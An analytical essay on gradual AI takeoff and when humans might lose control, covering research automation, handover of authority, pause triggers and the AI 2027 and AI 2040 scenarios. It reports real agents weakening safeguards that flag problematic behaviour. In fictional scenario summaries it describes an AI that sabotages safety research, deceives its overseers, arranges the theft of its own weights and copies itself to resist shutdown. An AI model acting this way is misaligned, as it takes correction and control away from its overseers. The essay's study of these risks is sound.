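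For now, people make the most important decisions. In September OpenAI reported that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. In November OpenAI said that humans are "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

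People may not stay central to AI research for long. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

### Where a gradual handover begins

None of these percentages marks the start of a handover, and it is hard to see how any could. Suppose people clearly direct AI research when AI does 1 percent of it. They clearly no longer direct it when AI does 100 percent, so some percentage point in between must make the difference, even though nobody can say which one. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap, after the question of how many grains of sand someone must remove before a heap stops being one. Directing the research is still different from not directing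 it, even if the boundary between them is vague.

The steps towards full automation may also have very unequal effects. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. In the simplest case, AI does a share s of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest as slowly as before:

speed of research = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share AI does | Speed compared with no AI |
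|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of AI research doubles its speed, and so does going from 98 to 99 percent automation. In practice, computing power and slow experiments would limit progress long before research became 100 times faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and people may remain the bottleneck in research that depends on judgment.

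A company can set its own capability threshold but may not know whether it has crossed it. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

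### Labour, approval and the power to take both back

The share of work AI does is also a poor measure of who is in charge. A company whose AI does 95 percent of the research while staff approve every training run could have more control than one whose AI does 30 percent and can change its own permissions. People can hand AI the work, the authority to approve it, or the power to take that authority back.

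| What people hand over | What AI systems do | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Write code, run experiments and analyse the results | Reject the work |
| Approval | Decide which results to use and which models to train or deploy | Overrule a decision, or start approving things themselves again |
| The power to take authority back | Control their own permissions and the means of stopping them | Ask, or try to use force |

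Investors face similar choices. An investor might pay an adviser to research shares, later let the adviser trade without asking, and still be able to dismiss the adviser at any time. An investor who moves the money into an irrevocable trust gives up that power, even if the same adviser keeps making the same trades.

AI companies have so far mostly handed over labour rather than authority. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude did nearly all the work on a broken software pipeline, diagnosing, repairing and testing it, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy the fix.

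People can lose the power of approval in practice without formally giving it up. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. The amount of checking needed varies widely. OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

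The power to take authority back from AI systems can also weaken without anyone handing it over. OpenAI reported on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI noticed and could respond. If an agent disabled such safeguards completely, its operators might still have every formal right to stop it but no longer know that they should.

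### Where the decision point lies

There is a good argument that the decision point comes when people give up the power to take authority back. Until then, they can still correct a mistake about labour or approval. Giving up that power rules out any later correction, so it fits the definition of an irreversible choice better than anything else AI companies do in their research. It could also be a recognisable act, such as a board letting an AI system control its own servers and passwords, or a government giving one legal powers that no later government could withdraw. Either could happen with an AI system only slightly better than the previous one.

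The main argument against this is that people could formally keep the power long after it had become too damaging to use. In that case, the last real choice would have come earlier, perhaps when they stopped approving the AI's decisions. How much earlier depends on how well they have kept their skills, how fast the AI works and how much they rely on it.

Several OpenAI teams that held sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This probably saved time, and it doesn't show that anyone has forgotten how to fix an experiment. But new researchers who always ask an AI agent may never learn to fix experiments alone, and a team that has stopped teaching may need months to start again.

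Dependence on AI agents also makes them harder to withdraw. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. If a team of ten made this trade and then had to withdraw the agents, it would have six people to do the work of ten.

Faster progress leaves less time for decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course. Similarly, if AI research were going ten times as fast as before and a board took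 two weeks to decide whether to withdraw an AI's authority, the AI would by then have made progress that used to take 20 weeks.

Taking authority away from one system can also shift the work to another. When OpenAI tightened security rules for its Astra model in August, the computing power it used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. A limit on self-improvement could also shift work to other models if it applied only to a company's most capable model.

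So the decision point could come at different stages in different companies. A company that hands over approval but keeps enough trained staff and practises working without AI can still choose whether to keep the power to take authority back. If a company hands over approval to save money and then dismisses the staff, it has largely made that choice already. As with the ten firms, a rule that also bound rivals could matter more than either company's own decision.

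### Problems that can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against relying on aligned superintelligence to solve our hardest problems, although that might be a reasonable plan if it is coming. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, with AI either taking over or solving all our other problems. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They think this progress would force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, including how to control new weapons, whether digital beings have rights and who may claim resources in space.

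Whether people can leave a problem to superintelligence depends on two dates:

a problem can wait if: date when people can use trustworthy superintelligent advice < date when the good options close

Suppose advice from aligned superintelligence becomes available in 2032. If nobody needs to settle who owns the minerals on an asteroid until 2040, that decision can wait for the advice. But if countries would sign a treaty to share power only before 2030, they would have to agree on it without that help. Some dangers, including a takeover by misaligned AI, could also arrive before the advice is available.

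MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why opportunities close early. People who make the first rule in a new field may set a precedent that later rules follow. Institutions also take time to change, and even a brilliant adviser may not be able to speed them up. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead, and its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced the trial results. Changing that rule would have helped only if somebody had done it before the pandemic.

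Another reason to decide early is that countries all have an incentive to agree to share the benefits of AI while they don't know which of them will lead. The philosopher John Rawls called choosing rules without knowing what position one will hold under them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. People also can't leave it to superintelligence to decide who should have access to superintelligence, because by then somebody will already control it.

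Acting early has its own risk, since people who settle a question before they understand it may lock in a bad answer. As in the redwood argument, keeping an option open has value while people are still learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals mostly avoid this risk by keeping choices open. For example, they would spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and make sure that many parties can use the best AI. Passing a permanent law on the rights of digital beings today would be much riskier than starting a programme to study them.

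Asking an AI system for advice is different from giving it authority. A government could ask one to draft a treaty and then reject the draft. Alignment is the hardest problem to delegate, because an untrustworthy system could tell people to trust it. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help to solve alignment, but it also says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. People would need a way to check the automated researchers' work without relying on those systems' own assurances.

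### The case for a deliberate handover

Some people want humanity to hand over authority on purpose. Teslo (2026) often encountered this view after moving to San Francisco and criticizes it in *Handing over humanity*. One person building AI at a large company told Teslo that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not their preferred outcome, but that they could see no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

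Others think it would be good in itself. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, as saying that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI understood and cared about people's interests better than any government, any human veto could make things worse. A permanent handover could also protect people from one another, because a future dictator could misuse the power to take authority back from AI, much as a ruler can abuse the power to suspend a constitution.

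Teslo objects that it isn't clear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Teslo also objects that most of humanity has never agreed to such an arrangement, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under it. People might live comfortably but no longer choose the direction of their civilisation. Teslo would consider this a serious loss even if the AI treated everyone well, so better alignment research could not fully answer these objections.

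Disagreement about timing is easier to analyse. Suppose an AI system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and ten more years of research would raise this to 99 percent. A handover now succeeds 90 percent of the time. If people wait, there is a chance r each year that somebody careless builds a dangerous system first, so the chance of success is:

0.99 × (1 − r)¹⁰

| Yearly risk from somebody careless | Chance of success after waiting ten years |
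|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% |
| 0.95% | 90% |
| 2% | 81% |

Waiting is better only if the yearly risk is below about 0.95 percent. Both sides could accept the same estimate of alignment and still disagree because one expects a more dangerous race. An enforceable agreement between the leading developers would strengthen the case for waiting by lowering that risk. The calculation leaves out Teslo's point that even a successful handover has a drawback, which favours waiting, and the benefits that people would miss in the meantime, which favour an earlier handover.

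People could also hand over authority for a year at a time, so that it lapsed unless they renewed it. This would let them learn from experience before making the handover permanent, and the AI would have to keep earning their support. The arrangement would work only if people could manage without the AI when its authority expired. If the staff had left and nobody remembered how to do the work, people would have to renew the AI's authority whatever they had learned.

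## Recognising a decision point before it has passed

A board that renews an AI system's authority every year may have no way to know which year is its last realistic chance to refuse. The governments that signed the Treaty of Rome did not foresee what Article 177 would lead to, and people living through a gradual takeoff could be just as unaware of what they are settling.

### Collingridge's dilemma

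In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described this difficulty for technologies in general. While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people use it widely and build it into their work. That use also makes them dependent on it.

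Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of choosing the right safety measure this year, and the chance rises by 10 points a year as they learn. The chance that the right measure would still work starts at 100 percent and falls by 10 points a year. Acting now has a 10 percent chance of success (0.1 × 1). Acting in year four has a 30 percent chance (0.5 × 0.6), and by year nine the chance is 10 percent again (1 × 0.1). The best time to act is year four or five, when people still choose wrongly about half the time.

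A gradual takeoff makes the dilemma milder if people learn about AI faster than they come to depend on it. Weaker AI provides evidence before the strongest AI exists, but in the meantime companies reorganise their work around the weaker AI.

### Turning points in hindsight

History seems to be full of decisions that people should have recognised, partly because historians know which ones to look at. A warning sign that came before most disasters may still usually be a false alarm. Suppose investigators find the same sign before nine of ten AI disasters, but it also appeared in 90 of the 1,000 projects that went well. A disaster then followed only 9 of the 99 times the sign appeared, or about 9 percent. Somebody who saw it beforehand would have had good reason to worry but no way to know whether a disaster would follow. Near misses help to correct the mistake of studying only disasters, but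 they leave less evidence than disasters do.

A good outcome can also hide how uncertain a decision was. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, yet a 1946 report on the question still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test looks safe in that respect today because scientists now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who approved it did not know that.

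Even when a choice made a great difference, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the organisations in Project Glasswing repaired a flaw that would have let attackers shut down a hospital, there is no record of the attack they prevented. People may then conclude that the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview was unnecessary. A failed precaution leaves much better evidence, since investigators can trace the damage back to it.

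### What people can learn along the way

Scientists usually take a long time to agree about a danger. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before a scientific consensus emerged. AI changes too fast for such a slow process. In one METR experiment, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI.

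Cotra is still fairly hopeful, because gradual progress has settled some old disputes. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, all of which has now happened. Researchers also have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. Cotra thinks scientists might agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, though with much weaker evidence than they have about tobacco or climate change.

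These examples are an advantage of a gradual takeoff, since in a sudden one people would have no weaker systems to study. But a run of harmless steps is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every new model carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would be a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of releasing twenty in a row without one. The twenty-first might also differ from the others in some way that nobody had tested, such as an ability to detect when people are watching it.

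Good safeguards can also remove the warnings, as Christiano feared. Suppose AI systems without safeguards would cause ten medium-sized failures a year and one large failure every ten years. People would see about 100 medium-sized failures before the first large one. If safeguards stop 95 percent of the medium-sized failures but none of the large ones, people would see about five. If safeguards stop 99 percent, the first failure anyone sees is as likely to be large as medium-sized.

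Some philosophers go further and argue that if a serious AI failure is certain and gets worse as AI becomes more capable, preventing today's failures makes the eventual one worse. In the same way, a climber who is certain to fall does better to fall early, from a low height. The argument holds only if the failure is certain. If people use the extra time to find the fault, stopping the early failures is clearly better. Companies could also keep much of the warning that early failures give, without the damage, by reporting the failures their safeguards caught.

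### Questions that evidence may answer too late

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, doubts that people will settle the fundamental disputes about AI safety before it is too late to change course. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, but doesn't claim the number is precise. Irving believes that people's actions in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and wants them to pause AI development now.

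One reason for the doubt is that nobody can yet test the systems that matter most. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with Irving, companies have plausible plans for aligning superintelligence, but all their evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. A method could work on all those models and still fail on a system that understood the tests better than its testers did.

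Timing is easier to study. Irving's largest uncertainty is whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that require judgment and long-term planning. METR's November tests address this directly. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models started to do well on such tasks, people would know that one possible barrier to rapid progress was weakening. So some of the disputes could narrow early, even if the one about aligning superintelligence doesn't.

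However, Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Cost is part of the problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars. A year later, the same exercise would take about 32,000 hours if the tasks had to lengthen as fast as METR's time horizons are growing.

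Measurements near the limit of a test are also very imprecise. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already felt much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from newer and harder tasks, so it can't show which forecast was better.

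Even testers with unusually good access can be unsure what their evidence means. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then speed up until it reaches superintelligence. More research labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of compute holding it back, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, and people may find out whether it does only after they have automated most of the research, when they would have less time to act on the answer.

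### The most influential time in history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", and many people who worry about AI believe something similar. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2022) stated this more precisely as the claim that we live at the most influential time ever. MacAskill defines a time's influence as how much good people can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them.

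Under this definition, influence depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's entire future but had no way of knowing it, and who therefore lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Similarly, people could have little influence at a decision point about AI because they don't recognise it.

MacAskill gives two arguments against the claim that ours is the most influential time. The first is that the claim is extremely unlikely before we look at any evidence, because only one time can be the most influential and there may be a vast number of times. If civilisation lasts a million centuries and we treat ours as a random one, the chance is one in a million. To raise it to 50 percent, we would need evidence about a million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The second argument is that people's ability to influence events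 has been growing, so we should expect later people to have more of it than we do.

The main reply to the first argument is that our century isn't a random one. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, we live very early in it, and early choices may shape everything afterwards. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single catastrophe could kill everyone. Economic growth is also unusually fast. It can stay that fast for only a small part of a long history, since at 3 percent a year output would multiply by about 10¹²⁸ in 10,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If these facts justify a 10 percent chance that the most influential century is among the next ten, each has an average chance of 1 percent, and evidence that favours ours being the most influential by 99 to 1 would raise that to 50 percent.

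The second argument depends on the trend continuing. If people or AI systems gained the power to fix their values permanently, later generations would know more but be able to change less. The two sides disagree about whether that will happen. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticises MacAskill for not saying how probable he thinks the claim is before and after considering the evidence. This criticism is fair because the conclusion depends so much on the starting probability.

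If we don't live at an especially influential time, people who want to do good might do better to save. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill adds that we should pass resources on to anyone likely to use them better, for example somebody with an 80 percent chance of making the right decision when ours is 60 percent. In a takeoff, though, the choice might no longer exist by the time that person could make it. If s is the chance that it is still open in five years, when the money will have grown by 28 percent, saving is better when:

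1.28 × 0.8 × s > 0.6

So saving is better if s is above about 59 percent. Someone who expects a point of no return within five years should spend now, even if another century is far more influential than ours. To decide whether to act, people only have to compare the present with the times when they or their successors could act instead. MacAskill's argument therefore does little to show that a takeoff has no decision points.

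### Early action, triggers and open options

The simplest response to this uncertainty is to act early on weak evidence. The If Anyone Builds It web page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which argues for international action, says there is a strong chance that nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late to respond. If the loss would be permanent, waiting for proof could be a very bad policy. But acting on weak evidence can also lead to bad rules. Cotra doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, but she fears that if policymakers relied less on science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI regulation.

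Triggers let people wait for better evidence without arguing about the response at the last minute. Like the companies' capability thresholds, they work only if the people who set them keep to them. When a trigger is reached also depends on the measure used. Naam found that extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. If both doubled every 3.6 months, the internal measure would reach the same trigger 18 months later. Naam also found that from June to October the internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones, so the delay would probably be longer.

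Collingridge preferred to keep options open so that people could correct mistakes they had failed to predict. According to Genus and Stirling, his suggestions included having several technologies available, limiting how entrenched any one became, and choosing systems that still work reasonably well when somebody makes an error. Many small units usually leave more options than a few very large ones that need specialised infrastructure. Keeping options open has the option value described earlier, but it costs money, and people still have to decide when to use the options. For example, a hospital that keeps staff able to work without AI still has to decide when to switch the AI off.

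### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose a government tests 1,000 AI models, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous, and pauses any model that scores above a trigger. Safe models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so the two groups' scores overlap. The table shows the harm from the government's mistakes in units of one unnecessary pause.

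| Trigger | Safe models paused | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | Total cost if a miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 450 | 2 | 473 | 678 |
| 45 | 278 | 7 | 344 | 946 |
| 50 | 143 | 16 | 301 | 1,729 |
| 55 | 60 | 31 | 369 | 3,145 |
| 60 | 20 | 50 | 520 | 5,020 |

The best trigger is just under 50 if a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 38 if it is 100 times as bad. A permanent catastrophe would be much worse than that, but setting the trigger very low could still be a mistake. At 40, more than four out of five alarms would already be false, and officials might stop obeying them. The government would then miss far more than two dangerous models.

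False alarms may also do more harm than they seem to. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. OpenAI's two short pauses did not cause a slump, and companies could reuse most of the data centres. But an industry-wide pause of several years might be much harder to reverse, and anyone setting a trigger for one should take that into account.

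Moving the trigger reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas better tests reduce both. If the standard deviation fell from 10 to 5, a trigger of 50 would pause 20 safe models and miss two dangerous ones. If it rose to 20, the same trigger would pause 278 safe models and miss 31 dangerous ones. Every trigger therefore becomes less reliable as AI capabilities get harder to measure.

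The trigger also has to leave time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete 100-hour tasks, a level chosen only for illustration, and the length of task it can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If a government needs six months to organise a pause, it has to start when AI can complete tasks of about 32 hours. If it has already passed the law, trained the inspectors and practised the shutdown, so that it needs only one month, it can wait until about 82 hours. Preparing early would give it five more months to collect evidence before deciding whether to pause.

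## Whether one fateful choice fits gradual growth

A government that has prepared to pause AI still has to give the order, and in a story about AI, that order would probably be the turning point. The claim that one such choice could settle humanity's future is stronger than the claim that decision points exist, because a gradual takeoff could contain a dozen decision points that each change the odds without any one of them settling the outcome.

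### Four conditions

One choice can settle the outcome only if a few people have the authority to make it, the options lead to very different outcomes, the result lasts, and nobody can correct it later.

A result can last a long time and still be reversible, because some results last only as long as people leave them alone. A dam may stand for centuries, but a government that wants the valley back can demolish it next year.

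Later corrections can quickly reduce how much the original choice matters. Suppose a good choice gives people a 90 percent chance of keeping control of AI and a bad one gives 10 percent, a difference of 80 percentage points. After a bad choice, people get n further chances to change course. Each has a 20 percent chance of success, and one success restores the 90 percent. The original choice then makes a difference of:

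80 × 0.8ⁿ percentage points

The difference is 80 points with no further chances, 33 with four, and about 9 with ten. Later choices could also undo a good decision, which would narrow the difference further.

Gradual growth is compatible with each of the four conditions. A company's board can have sole control of an AI that improves smoothly. Two options can have very different results even if the AI system is barely better than the last one, as when a government decides whether to give it powers that no later government may withdraw. Published weights stay public even if the model was only a small improvement. And a takeoff can be continuous but so fast that people have no time for a second attempt.

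Gradual growth does make some of the conditions less likely. Several developers can usually keep up with incremental progress, so authority is less concentrated. Each new system also resembles its predecessor, so releasing or withholding it tends to matter less. The number of chances to correct a mistake depends more on the takeoff's speed than on its smoothness. If a board can reconsider once a month, it gets 36 further chances in a three-year takeoff and three in a three-month takeoff. With the numbers above, its original choice would make a 41-point difference in the short takeoff and almost none in the long one.

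The best objection to the idea of a single fateful choice is that, if capability grows smoothly, a board that faces a momentous vote in October faced nearly the same vote in September and will probably face it again in November. If the board had an independent 40 percent chance of stopping a dangerous project in each of six months, it would stop the project 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁶), and no single vote would matter very much.

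This is a good reason to expect fewer fateful choices, but it doesn't exclude them. Even when the trend is smooth, other events can make one month stand out. Once a ship carrying chips has sailed or an AI system has finished designing its successor, people may have lost an option they had the day before. The votes are also unlikely to be independent. If the same ten people look at much the same evidence every month, most of them will vote the same way each time, so holding six votes will differ little from holding one.

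### The vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of this kind. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. In early 2026, its AI assistants help it make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. By September 2027, a system called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress every week. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

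Agent-4 doesn't have the goals its developers intended, and it secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. An older AI system finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise disturbs their workings, as if they had been using some of their intelligence to sabotage it. Other tests suggest Agent-4 thinks about deception when its work gives it no reason to. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. In October the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with some extra training and monitoring, or to slow down and reassess.

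The evidence is inconclusive, and the United States could lose its lead in a slowdown. If a week brought as much progress as a year used to, a two-month delay would give up what used to be nearly nine years of progress.

The story has two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in both, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, misaligned AI systems gain influence over government and industry, and in mid-2030 AI kills almost everyone. If it votes to slow down, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a weaker system whose reasoning researchers can read. By January 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned system.

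The vote to continue easily meets three of the conditions. Ten people decide, the endings are vastly different, and extinction is permanent. But people could still correct the mistake for a while. OpenBrain debates alignment again in November before it puts Agent-5 to work, and it could decide not to. By 2029 AI has captured political institutions so thoroughly that resistance would be hopeless. The point of no return therefore comes some time after the vote.

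The slower ending depends on several more choices, and if some of them had gone differently, the vote to slow down might not have saved anyone. The committee first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. OpenBrain's leaders agree to a shutdown only after researchers have questioned the copies separately and caught them contradicting one another. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of five other American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. Some of the people in charge consider seizing power but hold back. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project with China and even war, but end up doing nothing.

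Earlier choices matter too. OpenBrain had already let Agent-4 run its cybersecurity and much of its daily work. The committee votes only because researchers noticed the deception, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that the researchers would have missed it. The danger would then have been the same, but nobody would have faced a choice about it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, without planning a fork, by asking what would happen next. They scrapped the result and started again many times. The version they found plausible ended in the race. They added the other branch afterwards, over several drafts, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. The fork's position therefore shows where a hopeful story could plausibly diverge from the original, but it isn't evidence that the future depends on a vote like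 this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the slower ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, because the writers make it succeed to show that success is possible in theory. The criticism seems fair. In the slower ending, researchers get from the vote to an aligned system in about three months. But Kokotajlo, one of the writers, said in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that aligning superintelligence would obviously take longer than that, even with help from expert-level AI. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the aligned system of January 2028 is not yet the final superintelligence, but the pace is hard to believe.

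### The same story with close rivals

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, a much larger gap than the one between today's leading developers. A variation from early 2026, developed with the AI Futures Project's team, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. It also assumes that Agent-4 would resist a shutdown.

In this version Agent-4 expects the researchers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy before anyone has decided what to do. The president eventually orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, but by then DeepCent has used the stolen copy to improve its own AI. DeepCent then decides to shut down its copy too, but Agent-4 secretly copies itself to computers around the world before that shutdown is complete. One person still has the authority to order OpenBrain's shutdown of Agent-4, but the order achieves much less.

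The close rivals also mean that the government gives up less in a shutdown, because it can stop one company's AI and continue with another's. The president later moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor with a more trustworthy system. The president's power to overrule all the companies is the only part of the single choice that remains. Even that power would have been decisive only if OpenBrain had prevented the theft, and nobody in the story deliberately chooses weak security.

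### The successive decisions in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. In its main path, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project doesn't expect governments to do this, but it means the later events as predictions of what would follow if they did.

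This story also has a major choice near the beginning. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the next president has five main options. Under Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the government slows them by a few months while trying to stay ahead of China, and under Plan B it also sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time. Plan S shuts down the development of more capable AI, and Plan A slows it through a deal with China. These five leave out some options, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government wouldn't take over the companies, given how unpopular they are and how much legal power it has.

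The president's choice is only the first in a long series of decisions. The table follows Scott Alexander's description in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander wrote parts of the scenario. It adds details from Kokotajlo's interview and from an unofficial guide, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*.

| Decision | Time in the story | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States proposes a deal and China accepts | 2029 | Yes, either side can withdraw |
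| Both countries declare their AI chips, move them to inspected sites and stop new training | After the deal | Yes, though each now knows where the other's chips are |
| Companies resume training and publish their research methods | After long negotiations | They can stop training, but can't recall the methods |
| Countries build new data centres where a rival can destroy them | 2030s | Yes, at enormous cost |
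| Both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability | Early 2030s | Mostly, if the weights stay secure |
| They pause at the level of the best human experts | Mid-2030s | Yes, they can resume at any time |
| AI takes over most jobs and governments pay everyone a dividend | From 2033 | Slowly; only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37 |
| Governments give aligned AI the final say over things such as nuclear weapons | About 2040 | Probably not |
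| AI systems build superintelligence | 2040 or later | No |

The handover around 2040 is the clearest candidate for a fateful choice. Elected leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI system would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an order to launch them. Alexander wants this because people could otherwise still start a war or break the deal. If the AI later turned out to be misaligned, people would have given up the means to take back its authority.

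Before that, Plan A tries to keep almost everything reversible. Kokotajlo describes four principles: slow the research down, make it public, let many companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, countries are supposed to return roughly to where they were before it.

The principle of publishing research partly conflicts with this aim. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that someone would publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres much less useful. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of such ideas. One of the scenario's writers was open to this if it had enough political support, but thought secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both concerns are reasonable, and publication is the least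 reversible of the plan's early steps.

### What keeps the deal in force

Plan A doesn't rely on trust between the United States and China. Inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres and chip factories. The writers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly because large data centres use too much electricity to hide. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo says the initial verification equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

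China has a reason to sign because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The United States has less to gain from a tie, but its government would fear losing control of AI or seeing one company become too powerful.

The plan enforces the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach, America in Mongolia and China in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular coded messages from the other to keep working. If the deal fails, each country is supposed to make sure the other loses its new computing power.

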